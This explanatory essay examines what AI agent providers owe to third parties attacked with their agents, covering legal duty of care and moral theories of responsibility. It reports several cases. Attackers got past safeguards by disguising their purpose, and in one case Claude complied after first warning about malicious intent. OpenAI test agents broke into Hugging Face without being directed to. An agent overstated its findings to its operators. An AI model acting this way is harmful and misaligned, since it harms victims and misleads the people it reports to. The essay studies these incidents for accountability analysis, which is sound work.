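# What providers of general-purpose AI agents owe to people attacked with them

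## How general-purpose agents are used against people who never used them

A general-purpose AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using websites. In a developer guide quoted in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), OpenAI describes agents as able to "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". "General-purpose" means that the system was not built for one particular job. A product that repairs a company's software can also search another company's network for a way in, because both jobs consist mainly of reading code, running commands and interpreting the results. Since 2025, criminals and state-backed groups have used such agents to break into businesses, healthcare providers and government offices. The victims may never have bought, used or agreed to anything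 connected with the agent, and what its maker owes them is unsettled in both law and ethics.

Every such case involves four parties. The provider develops the model or agent and makes it available to others. Examples are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The deployer builds the provider's model into its own service or sets an agent to work. The user gives the instructions and may also be the deployer. The third-party victim is a person or organization harmed by an attack in which the agent played a part, who was not its user and had no contract with the provider.

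A chatbot returns text. If the text explains how to break into a server, a person still has to understand it, find a server, type the commands and cope with whatever goes wrong. An agent works in a loop. The user sets a goal, and the model proposes an action, say a command that lists the machines on a network. A program around the model runs the command and feeds the output back, the model picks the next action in the light of that output, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it. With Claude Code the commands run from the user's own terminal, while the model that chooses them runs on servers elsewhere. So an attacker gets labor from the system as well as knowledge, and needs less skill and fewer accomplices. The provider, for its part, can monitor the work while it is going on and cut it off, which the maker of a crowbar cannot do. (Models that anyone may download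 are another matter, since they can run on the attacker's hardware, out of the provider's sight.)

### Three routes to harm

In a *directed attack*, a user tells the agent to attack someone and the agent does some or all of the work. In *assisted planning*, the user gets help planning an attack and then carries it out himself, which requires only a chatbot. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT produced a "personalized plan" for a woman to murder her husband, and other lawsuits concern shootings and stalking. In an *undirected attack*, the agent attacks someone whom nobody intended to harm. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

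The distinction matters because the provider's defenses differ. Directed attacks and assisted planning both put a wrongdoer between the provider and the victim, and courts often find that an intervening crime ends the responsibility of those who acted earlier. In an undirected attack, the provider has no such criminal to blame and may itself have started the agent. In assisted planning, the system only supplies words to a user, so the provider can raise free speech arguments. Those arguments are harder to make when the system itself has run commands on the victim's computer.

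Some attackers choose each step the agent takes, while others set a broad aim and let the agent decide which files to steal or how to get into a network the attacker does not understand. The latter attacks are still directed, because the user wanted somebody attacked, but the less the user decides, the harder it is to describe the agent as a passive instrument.

### What attackers have done with agents

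A criminal can use an agent to carry out much of an extortion campaign. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes one criminal's use of Claude Code in a campaign that potentially affected at least 17 organizations within about a month, including government, healthcare, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, collected passwords inside the networks it entered, and extracted and sorted personal, medical and financial records. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data instead of encrypting the victims' files, as ransomware gangs traditionally do. Claude analyzed the financial records to estimate how much each victim might pay, then drafted ransom notes with threats tailored to the victim's industry. The notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, occasionally more, and set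 deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. Anthropic did not report what the victims paid, if anything, so their losses are unknown.

Humans did even less in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed that November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated, from the volume and speed of the requests, that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Human operators chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. In one sequence, the agent spent one to four hours finding a flaw and building a way to exploit it, and the operator spent two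 to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. The agent overstated what it had found and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

In both campaigns, the attackers evaded Anthropic's safeguards against misuse (trained refusals, filters and monitoring) by disguising the purpose of their work. Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases and built new detection methods afterwards.

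Nearly all of this information comes from the provider, which holds the logs and has its own interests in how the events are described. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) notes that independent researchers disputed the November disclosure because it lacked indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let outsiders recognize an attack in their own records. A victim preparing a lawsuit would have the same difficulty checking the provider's account.

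The evidence is better for a breach in Mexico a few months later, because investigators recovered a forensic record of it. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker compromised nine Mexican government agencies. Check Point Research describes a single operator, while *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (Live Science, 2026) describes a small group. The attack used two providers' products, Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Live Science, citing the security company Gambit Security, reports the theft of 195 million identities with tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so the larger number presumably counts records rather than living people, but even a much lower figure would include much of the population.

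*Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, quotes a news account of Gambit's findings on the Mexican case. Gambit found that Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent, but later complied and executed thousands of commands on government networks. If that is right, the danger was recognizable from the conversation while there was still time to stop, which would interest any plaintiff's lawyer. Anthropic investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts.

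Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the largely automated method of the November campaign had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which carry additional safeguards. Some of these cases do not fit neatly into four parties. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into one software company and through it took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The victims include the software company, those customers and the people whose details the customers held, each group a step further from the attacker and from Anthropic.

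ShinyHunters affiliates also stole API keys, the credentials that let a business's software use an AI model, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Someone who directs an agent with a stolen key has no account with the provider and has not accepted its terms. The key's rightful owner is a paying customer and also a victim, and the attacker's activity appears under the owner's name. The provider therefore learns nothing about the attacker by checking the owner's identity, however carefully it does so.

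### The position of a stranger

A customer worried about an agent can read the provider's documentation, negotiate terms or buy something else, but a person attacked with an agent she never used has none of these choices. No one warns her that an attacker has chosen her, and she cannot refuse a risk that arises between two other parties. Organizations have some control because they can fix known flaws and protect their passwords, and a provider will say so in court. That argument is weaker against people whose records are stolen from an organization, such as taxpayers, who cannot withhold their records from a tax office even if its servers are poorly defended.

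A person attacked with an agent may not learn that one was involved. A break-in leaves traces on the victim's machines, but the provider holds the instructions to the agent and its replies. In the November campaign, Anthropic notified affected entities "as appropriate", which leaves the decision with the company that might be sued. The people whose data was in those entities' systems have even less access to the evidence.

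The attacker is the obvious person to sue, but suing them is often useless. Nobody has publicly identified the person behind the Mexican breach. The espionage group worked for a foreign state, and US law gives foreign states broad immunity from suit. Anthropic learned that two operators in a campaign against roughly fifty organizations were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and a judgment for millions of dollars against a student on another continent is worth very little. The provider is easy to identify and locate, and it has money. That explains why victims might turn to it, but is not by itself a reason why it should pay.

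### Why the provider's terms do not settle the matter

Providers limit their liability to customers through terms of service, which typically forbid misuse and restrict the damages a customer can recover. Many also send disputes to private arbitration instead of court. These terms ordinarily do not bind a person who never agreed to them, because a contract requires consent. The US Supreme Court applied that principle in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002). An employee had agreed to arbitrate any dispute with his employer, and a federal agency later sued the employer over his dismissal. The Court held that the arbitration agreement did not bind the agency, which had never agreed to it.

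There are exceptions. In *Arthur Andersen v. Carlisle* (2009), the Court recognized that state contract law sometimes lets a party enforce a contract against an outsider, for example when the outsider has claimed benefits under it. A hacked clinic claims no benefit from the hacker's subscription, so that exception hardly fits. The case is harder if the victim is also a customer. The clinic may use the same provider, perhaps to transcribe notes, under terms that cover any dispute between them. Disney made a similar argument in 2024 against a man whose wife had died after a meal at a restaurant in its Florida resort. He had once signed up for a trial of Disney's streaming service, and the terms included an arbitration clause. Disney dropped the argument after a public outcry, and no court ruled on it.

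The same principle also works against the stranger. When a user promises the provider not to attack anyone, the person attacked ordinarily cannot sue for breach of that promise, because it was made to the provider. She has to base her claim on a statute or on tort, the law of civil wrongs for which an injured person can seek compensation.

### Has a victim sued?

News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no damages suit by the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack against the provider whose model the attacker used, though an unreported suit or a private settlement could exist. The reported suits come from other plaintiffs and mostly concern attacks that no one directed the AI to carry out. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face intrusion. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin,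 2026) reports that the suit seeks no damages and that Hugging Face is not a party. LASST's founder told Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, that the group wants legal mechanisms that trace such harms to a responsible person or company. In November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits asked a California court for an injunction against five AI companies. The same month, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging inadequate safeguards and obstruction of the state's investigations, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

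Hugging Face knew whose agents had broken in, but it did not plan to sue. According to InternetUA's *OpenAI та Anthropic можуть опинитися під судом через атаки ШІ* (2026), its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CNN that he did not intend to take OpenAI to court, although he thought companies should answer for such incidents. It is therefore not very surprising that victims who know far less have not sued, and the absence of suits is weak evidence about whether their claims would have merit.

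A victim who sued over a directed attack would probably plead negligence, which requires proof of five things. The first is duty, which means that the provider owed reasonable care to people in the victim's position. A judge decides this question. The second is breach, which means that the provider took less care than the duty required. The third is factual cause, which means that the harm would not have happened without the breach. This is difficult to prove if the attacker could have switched to another company's model. The fourth is proximate cause, which means that the breach and the harm are connected closely enough for liability to be fair, given that a criminal acted in between. The fifth is a loss of a kind that negligence law compensates, and a ransom payment or a copied database may not qualify.

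## Moral reasons for and against holding the toolmaker responsible

Judges deciding questions of duty and proximate cause draw on moral ideas about when one person should answer for what another has done. Philosophers and legal theorists have argued about those ideas for decades, usually with guns, reservoirs and polluting factories in mind. Their theories lead to different conclusions about whether toolmakers are responsible for harm that others do with their tools.

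A man subscribes to a general-purpose agent and tells it to break into a small medical clinic. The agent gets in through remote-access software that the clinic has put off updating, copies the patient records and drafts a ransom note. The provider's automated filter had flagged the man's session as a probable break-in a day before the copying began and queued the flag, but nobody reviewed it. The clinic, which has never used the agent, loses $100,000 in ransom, repairs and canceled appointments.

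The provider might owe the clinic *prevention* (reasonable steps to stop the attack), *compensation* for the loss, or *notice and help* afterwards, such as a prompt warning, the agent's logs and a list of the records the man took.

### The attacker's own choice

The best-known argument against holding the toolmaker responsible comes from *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They started from the way people talk about causes outside court. A fire needs oxygen, but people blame the short circuit or the dropped cigarette. As Summers (2018) explains in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Hart and Honoré thought that people pick out whatever was abnormal in the circumstances and give special weight to free and deliberate human acts. When someone knowingly and deliberately exploits a situation that another person created, the later act breaks the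 causal connection between the first person and the harm. This holds even if the later act was natural and probable, so the provider can use the argument while admitting that it expected some subscribers to attack somebody. On this view, the man caused the clinic's loss and the provider only created the conditions for it. The view resembles the legal doctrine of superseding cause.

Honoré later defended drawing the line there in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005), arguing that people's sense of who they are depends on having successes and failures of their own. If everyone who made an outcome possible shared in it equally, a student's exam result would belong as much to the parents, teachers and doctor as to the student. Summers adds that psychological experiments support Hart and Honoré's two principles as a description of how people judge causes. But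 Honoré acknowledges the objection that a habit that serves people well in explaining events may be a poor guide to who should pay for them.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that one person can cause another's voluntary act. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in English criminal cases, builds on his view that the more expectable a later act was, the less likely it is to break the causal connection between the earlier person's conduct and the harm. It also matters how strongly the earlier person pushed the later one to act. In the clinic case these considerations conflict. Once the filter had flagged the session, a theft of records was highly expectable. Yet the provider did not push the man at all, since he already wanted to extort somebody before he began using the agent.

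Hart and Honoré also did not think that the person who acted earlier always escapes responsibility. Honoré lists giving someone an opportunity to do harm among the possible grounds of responsibility, along with bearing a risk, as employers do for wrongs their employees commit at work. Gardner, in an encyclopedia entry also titled *Causation in the Law*, notes that Hart and Honoré were reluctant to say that a person who sells a killer his gun straightforwardly causes the death. The seller might still be responsible on some other ground.

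Makers of general tools can also argue that the user decides what the tool is for, and that they usually don't know who the user is or what he is doing. If makers had to answer for every use, honest customers would have to pay more because of other people's crimes, or would lose the tool. Responsibility also has to stop somewhere. In Honoré's example, a doctor who fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive is not responsible for a murder that the resulting child commits. These arguments are persuasive when the maker knows nothing of the attack. But the provider in the clinic case had a warning in its queue, and a company may be responsible for a use it had reason to notice even if it can't answer for every use.

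### Enabling harm

Many moral philosophers hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. For example, pushing a man into a river is worse than failing to throw him a rope. Selling someone the means to do harm fits neither description well, and some philosophers call it enabling. In a narrower sense, a person enables harm by removing an obstacle that would have stopped it, such as by pulling away a log between a rolling boulder and a hiker. Philippa Foot and Samuel Rickless treat enabling as morally equivalent to allowing, while Jeff McMahan and others think many cases of enabling are as bad as doing the harm oneself.

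In their book on global poverty, Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat enabling harm as a separate category. They count supplying the means of harm as enabling, and think that doing so knowingly is an especially troubling way to contribute to harm. Their example is a rich country that sells arms to a dictatorship, which uses them to terrorize its population. Woollard (2019) replied to the book in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*.

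An arms exporter knows who the customer is, but the provider knew only that some subscribers would misuse the agent, until its own filter flagged this man and gave it a reason to look at him. Unlike someone who has sold a rifle, the provider was still supplying the means of attack, and it kept doing so for a whole day after the flag. Whether it did so "knowingly" is debatable, since no employee had read the flag. But even if Foot and Rickless are right and its conduct is no worse than allowing harm, allowing a $100,000 loss is hard to defend if somebody could have stopped it by reading a message.

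### Complicity by degrees

A complicit person contributes to somebody else's wrong without being its main author. *Complicity* (Kutz 2000) is mainly about wrongs that people commit in groups. According to Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, common sense holds people accountable only for harms that they made a difference to and could control. Members of a large group can often say truthfully that they meet neither condition. Kutz, whose examples include the bombing of Dresden, argues that anyone who intentionally takes part in a joint wrong is accountable for it in some form, whatever difference he made. The provider did not mean to take part in the extortion, so this argument does not defeat the obvious excuse that the man could have used another company's model. Kutz separately discusses people who aid a wrong without intending to promote it. He calls this facilitation, and it is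 at most what the provider did.

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, require no shared purpose. In their view a person is complicit if he contributes to a wrong, neither involuntarily nor by accident, while knowing of the wrong and knowing that he contributes to it. Culpable ignorance of his contribution can take the place of knowledge. How much blame he deserves is a matter of degree, and Reagle's *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the formula:

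CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the contributor's blameworthiness, BF the badness of the main wrong, CF the size of the contribution, and SP the extent to which the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. RF is the contributor's responsibility, which depends on whether he acted voluntarily, knew he was contributing and knew the act was wrong. Because RF appears in both terms, a contributor with no responsibility deserves no blame, however much he contributed.

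The provider does not share the man's purpose, so SP is zero and the formula reduces to RF × BF × CF. Extorting a clinic is bad (BF), and the agent carried out most of the attack (CF). The man could have used another agent, but this does not help the provider much, because Lepora and Goodin count the contribution an act might make as well as the one it made. The remaining factor is responsibility (RF). Nobody at the company knew of the attack, so the clinic would have to show that the ignorance was culpable, which depends on facts about the company's queue of flags. A provider that gets forty flags a day and leaves them unread for a weekend has little excuse, but one that gets a million, nearly all of them false, may have read as many as anyone could fairly expect.

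### Imposing risk on people who did not agree to it

A toolmaker's responsibility may not depend on blame, since a person can owe money for harm without having behaved badly. *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) argues that victims have a right to compensation for injuries from *non-reciprocal* risks, which are "greater in degree and different in order" from the risks the victims impose in return. Two pilots flying in the same area endanger each other about equally, so neither owes the other anything for a collision unless one of them flew carelessly. But a pilot endangers the people in the houses below, who do not endanger him, so he should pay if he crashes into a house, even if he flew carefully.

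The social value of flying doesn't change that result. In a Minnesota case of 1910, a captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock through a storm. The court agreed that this was reasonable but still upheld a $500 award for the damage. Fletcher explains that everyone has a right to roughly the same security from risk, so someone who imposes more than his share of risk on others may often carry on, but has to pay the people he injures.

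The clinic poses no comparable danger to the provider, so the risk looks non-reciprocal. But a criminal carries out the attack, whereas in most of Fletcher's examples the harm comes directly from the defendant's own activity, such as blasting or crop dusting. Applying his theory here means treating the offer of a capable agent to the public as a risk the provider itself creates. Fletcher comes close to this when he discusses bystanders injured by defective cars. He writes that the real question is whether motorists as a whole should pay more for cars so that manufacturers can cover their liability to pedestrians. By the same reasoning, subscribers would pay a little more so that the provider could compensate clinics.

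Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral basis for this principle. He argues that two other considerations override it, namely how far each side could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the risky activity. Both seem to favor the clinic in this case, because the provider collects the subscription fees and, after the flag, could have stopped the attack more easily than anyone except the attacker. The disagreement between Fletcher and Slavny would matter more if the clinic had ignored repeated warnings about its software while the provider had no sign of trouble. Fletcher could still find for the clinic unless its neglect made the risks reciprocal again, but Slavny would have strong grounds to find against it.

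The clinic also never agreed to any of this, but its lack of consent is not decisive. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that if people needed the actual consent of everyone they endangered, any resident could veto all driving in her town, and her neighbors could veto the way she heats her house. Asking what people would hypothetically agree to does not help much, because reasonable people follow different rules under uncertainty. Yet Hansson also rejects the usual practice in risk analysis of permitting a risk whenever total benefits exceed total harms. A factory might pass that test even though its neighbors suffer all the pollution and receive little of the profit.

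Hansson starts instead from a right not to be exposed to risk by others. He thinks a greater benefit to the exposed person could override this right, but a benefit to somebody else could not. If that were the only exception, nobody would be allowed to drive past a stranger. He therefore also allows people to impose risks on each other within a system that benefits each of them. The system must share its advantages fairly, since otherwise a class of workers could bear nearly all the danger for a tiny gain. He concludes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to ..."

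Under this test, the provider has to give the clinic itself a justification for exposing it to risk, and benefits to subscribers are not enough. The provider could argue that agents make software cheaper and more secure for everyone, including clinics. That is a serious argument, but much less convincing if the safeguards are mostly not put into practice and the clinic has no recourse when they fail. Hansson leaves open whether a person "risks" an outcome only by making it more likely or also by contributing to it. This matters if the man would otherwise have used an equally capable agent from a competitor, because the provider then contributed to the attack without making it much more likely.

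### The cheapest way to avoid the loss

Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which founded much of the economic study of tort law, argues that the law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and precautions. It can do so by placing the loss on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party who could prevent the accident at least expense. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) turned this into a rule for judges. A judge has to decide only who was in the best position to compare the cost of the precaution with the cost of the accident and to act on the answer. She doesn't have to work out whether the precaution was worth its cost.

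The man could have avoided the clinic's loss at no cost by not attacking it, but a court can't influence him if it can't find him, which leaves the provider and the clinic. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewing a flag costs $20 and that one flag in 500 marks a real attack. The provider would then spend $10,000 to catch one attack, a tenth of the clinic's loss. Suppose also that the software update costs a clinic $2,000 and that one clinic in 200 suffers such an attack each year. Clinics would then spend $400,000 for every attack they averted, although the updates would also keep out criminals who use no agent. On these figures, the provider can prevent the loss at a much lower cost than the clinics can. If half of the attackers it stopped went on to succeed with another company's agent, its cost per loss averted would double to $20,000, still far less than the clinics would spend.

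Now suppose that only one flag in 10,000 is real. Catching an attack then costs $200,000, twice what the clinic loses, so a sensible provider would leave the flags unread. A judge who asked whether the provider had been careless would probably not hold it liable. Under the test that Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed, it might still have to pay, because it was in the best position to make that calculation and to look for a better filter. The test's weakness is that it ignores what the parties deserve. If clinics could protect themselves more cheaply, they would bear the loss, no matter how little they had done to invite the attack. Calabresi recognized this problem and held that the law may not cut costs in ways that are unjust.

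### Without the flag, and with a text editor

Two changes to the case show which facts each theory depends on. In the first, the man does the same thing but no flag appears. In the second, he uses no agent and writes his break-in script and ransom note in a plain text editor, whose maker had no contact with him after selling him a copy.

| Theory | Flag that nobody reviewed | No flag | Text editor |
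|---|---|---|---|
| Hart and Honoré | The man alone caused the loss | Same | Same |
| Enabling harm | Provider kept supplying the means after a warning | Weaker, since it had only general knowledge | Negligible |
| Complicity | Some blame if the ignorance was culpable | None, unless the provider chose not to look | None |
| Fletcher | Provider owes compensation | Same | Maker owes nothing |
| Hansson | Exposure hard to justify to the clinic | Depends on how fair the whole system is | Exposure acceptable |
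| Cheapest cost avoider | Probably the provider | Depends on the cost of detection | Probably the clinic |

Nobody thinks the maker of the text editor is responsible, though the theories explain this differently. The maker knows nothing about the man, and could find out only by monitoring what all its customers write, which would do them great harm. On Fletcher's theory, the danger that a neighbor will type something nasty is one of the background risks that everyone imposes on everyone else.

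The missing flag matters most to complicity, which depends on what the provider knew or should have known, and least to Fletcher. He excuses unavoidable ignorance, but observes that people who take up dangerous activities such as blasting usually know the characteristic risks. Providers have published reports of criminals using their agents, so they can hardly claim not to know about the general danger. The reason there was no flag also matters. A good filter may have missed a well-disguised attack, or the provider may never have built a filter. If ignorance were culpable only when there was a flag, a provider could avoid all blame by choosing not to check for attacks.

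### Why one duty does not bring the others with it

The captain in the storm owed compensation even though he had no duty to prevent the damage, since putting to sea would have been foolhardy. Fletcher concludes that a victim can have a right to payment without a right to stop the activity. If this also holds for AI agents, the provider may keep selling them, and the clinic can only claim compensation, not complain that the provider should have sold a weaker agent.

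A provider may also have a duty to prevent attacks without owing compensation to the victims. Hart and Honoré's principle concerns who caused a loss that has already happened, so it leaves room for a duty to prevent one. Someone who sees a burglar at a neighbor's window ought to call the police, but few people would say he owes her the price of the stolen silver if he doesn't. The economic argument doesn't require compensation either, because a fine equal to the clinic's loss would give the provider the same reason to read its flags, though the clinic would receive nothing. Calabresi's followers might prefer the fine in some cases, since a clinic that expects full repayment has less reason to update its software.

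Some philosophers do tie compensation to prevention. The legal philosopher Haris Psarras discusses the *continuity thesis*, on which a duty to repair harm replaces an earlier duty that the wrongdoer can no longer fulfill. Psarras notes that even critics of the thesis grant that it explains why the same person has both duties. On this view, the clinic can claim compensation if the provider should have acted on the flag. If the provider did everything it owed and the attack still succeeded, the thesis does not support a claim, and the clinic would need an argument like Fletcher's.

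A provider may owe the victim notice even when it is not at fault. Suppose that the provider did everything right, no flag appeared, and an engineer came across the session a month later. The company perhaps owes no money, but it knows which records the man took and which password he used, and the clinic may know neither. Telling the clinic takes little effort and could prevent a second attack. The ordinary duty to help someone in danger, when helping is easy, seems sufficient to require it. Hansson gives some further support, because he holds that even an acceptable risk overrides the exposed person's right without cancelling it, so the provider may still owe her something.

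A provider that reports a customer to a supposed victim discloses what the customer did in private, and sometimes the report will be wrong. The "attacker" might be a security tester whom the clinic hired, for instance. These are reasons to check before sending a warning, but they don't affect whether the provider should pay compensation. Compensation is also not a substitute for notice. Even if an insurer covered the clinic's whole loss, the patients would still need to know that a stranger has their records.

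## When a provider owes strangers a duty of care

A company sued for negligence usually begins by asking the judge to dismiss the case. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. If the company owed the plaintiff no duty of care, there is no claim, and the case ends before the company has to hand over any documents. The hacked clinic would then never learn what the provider's filter had flagged or when.

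A judge rules on duty for a whole class of cases, asking whether companies that run agents owe a duty of care to the people their users attack. Whether the provider was careless in a particular case is a question of breach, which normally goes to a jury.

### Creating a risk or failing to prevent one

US judges often adopt rules from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a nonbinding statement of tort law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under section 7, someone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has to use reasonable care, even toward strangers, as a driver does toward pedestrians. On that basis, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that AI developers already owe a duty to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. In one of its examples, a company releases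 a general-purpose system without reasonably effective safeguards, and a bad actor uses it to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of property damage. The paper says the company could plausibly be liable under existing law.

A criminal's involvement does not by itself remove the duty. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits" someone else's misconduct, as when a house sitter leaves the front door open and a thief walks in.

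Under Section 37, people who have not created the risk owe no duty of care, however easily they could have helped, unless an exception applies. Most of the exceptions depend on a special relationship, such as that between a jailer and a prisoner or an employer and an employee. The best known comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case about a psychotherapist whose patient had threatened to kill someone.

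The outcome can therefore depend on how the judge describes what the provider did. The clinic will say that the company built an agent capable of breaking into networks, rented it to a stranger and ran the model on its own servers during the break-in. The provider will say that a criminal attacked the clinic and that it failed to catch him. Both descriptions are accurate, but they lead to different rules. If the judge adopts the clinic's, the provider owes a duty unless it can justify an exception. If she adopts the provider's, it owes no duty unless the clinic can show a special relationship, such as a jailer's custody of a prisoner, which a software subscription does not much resemble.

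The Restatement's comments mostly favor the clinic here. According to a comment on section 37, courts should look at the defendant's entire conduct rather than the particular step he left out. A driver who fails to brake has still created the risk, because he was driving. By the same reasoning, leaving a flag unread is part of running an agent. Under a comment on section 7, conduct creates a risk if it leaves others in more danger than they would have faced without it, including danger from the misconduct of third parties.

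The provider can use that definition to argue that it didn't create the risk if the attacker could have rented an equally capable agent elsewhere, since the clinic would have been in about as much danger either way. But a judge should be wary of this argument. Every company selling such agents could make it, and then none of them would have created a risk that exists only because they all sell them.

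The clinic has a different problem with section 7, which covers only *physical harm*, defined in the Restatement as injury to the body or damage to land and tangible things. An attack that disables a ventilator or wrecks a furnace qualifies. Copied records and a ransom payment probably do not, so the clinic could not rely on the default duty for most of its $100,000 loss. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proposes that courts change the law by extending the duty to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. An agent that breaks into a network and drafts the ransom note seems to meet that condition.

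### Why judges screen claims about cars and guns

If a foreseeable crime were enough to create a duty, the seller of almost anything dangerous would have to face a jury. Carmakers know that some buyers will drive drunk, and gun makers know that some guns will reach robbers. Comment h to section 19 explains that judges screen claims against such sellers as a question of duty, instead of leaving them all to juries, because the alleged carelessness can be hard to separate from selling the product at all. A jury hearing a case about one pedestrian's death is badly placed to decide whether ordinary car sales should make manufacturers liable for drunk driving. Section 7 therefore lets a judge rule out a duty for a class of cases if the judge states the principle or policy that justifies the exception.

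Van der Merwe and colleagues note that some courts have used this power to protect gun makers even where the misuse was foreseeable, partly because liability seemed socially undesirable or hard to administer. Congress has since restricted most such suits by statute. The researchers expect that states may disagree about AI developers as they did about guns.

How far this concern protects an agent provider depends on what the victim says it should have done. A judge may well dismiss her claim if she says the company should never have released a model so good at finding software flaws, because defenders also need that tool. The concern protects the company less if she says it kept serving an account for a day after its own filter had flagged a break-in, because cutting off that account would barely affect honest customers. Carmakers have historically had no comparable way to intervene during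 a trip.

### California's two steps

Anthropic and OpenAI are both headquartered in San Francisco, so California law will govern some of these suits. The state's leading case is *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). Three athletes whose coach had sexually abused them when they were teenagers sued the sport's national governing body and the US Olympic Committee. The California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who sues over a failure to protect her must first show a special relationship, or some other circumstance that creates a duty to protect. If she does, the court then asks whether policy reasons justify limiting that duty. The claim against the governing body, which could bar coaches from its competitions, survived, but the claim against the Olympic Committee failed.

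The first step does not apply to defendants who created the risk, because a California statute already requires everyone to use ordinary care. Two cases show how courts decide whether a defendant created the risk. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered cash to the first listener who reached a disc jockey driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another motorist off the road, killing him. The court held that the station had created the risk, even though the teenagers were the ones driving. In *Jane Doe No. 1 v. Uber Technologies* (2022), men posing as Uber drivers had assaulted several women, who argued that Uber's business model made it easy to pose as a driver. An appeals court held that even if the crimes were foreseeable, Uber had not created the risk, because the assaults were not a necessary component of its business.

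The clinic's case resembles each of these in part. Like Uber, the provider did not want the crime or encourage it, whereas the radio station practically invited people to speed. But the agent searched the clinic's network, chose commands and copied files, while Uber's app did not drive the impostors' cars. I expect a court would find it harder to treat the agent's actions as a mere failure to protect by the provider, at least if the user gave only a general instruction.

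The policy reasons come from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), in which a guest cut his hand on a cracked tap in his host's bathroom. The court listed seven factors:

- how foreseeable the harm was;
- how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered injury;
- how closely the defendant's conduct is connected with the injury;
- how much moral blame attaches to that conduct;
- whether a duty would help to prevent future harm;
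- what burden it would place on the defendant and the community;
- whether insurance is available, and at what cost.

Foreseeability favors the clinic because California courts ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and providers' own reports describe extortion with agents. The injury is also easy to establish, but a close connection between the provider's conduct and that injury is harder to show. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using Apple's FaceTime video-calling app hit a family's car on a Texas highway and killed their five-year-old daughter. The parents noted that Apple had patented a feature to lock the app while its user was driving, which suggests that the company had foreseen the danger. The California appeals court still found no duty, largely because the connection between the phone's design and the crash was too tenuous. A victim of an agent attack could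 reply that the connection is closer in their case because the agent carried out the break-in itself, whereas FaceTime distracted a driver.

The burden on the provider probably matters most. If a duty required a provider to work out the purpose of every session, it would have to inspect a huge amount of private work and would block many legitimate security testers. A duty to respond reasonably once its systems have detected a probable attack is far less burdensome, and failing to respond is also more blameworthy. The court can limit the duty in this way. In *Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016), the California Supreme Court held that companies using asbestos owed a duty to members of a worker's household who inhaled fibers from his clothes. It accepted that other people might also be in danger, but excluded them to keep the number of claims manageable.

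### Fertilizer, guns and airliners

Courts have already decided cases about mass killings committed with ordinary products. In April 1995, Timothy McVeigh destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb made largely from ammonium nitrate, a common fertilizer, and killed 168 people. Victims sued ICI Explosives, which they said had made the fertilizer. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their suit. The ruling was formally about causation, but it depended on foreseeability, which also matters to duty. The court reasoned that very few people could obtain the right ingredients, mix them correctly and set them off, so the maker did not have to anticipate such an attack.

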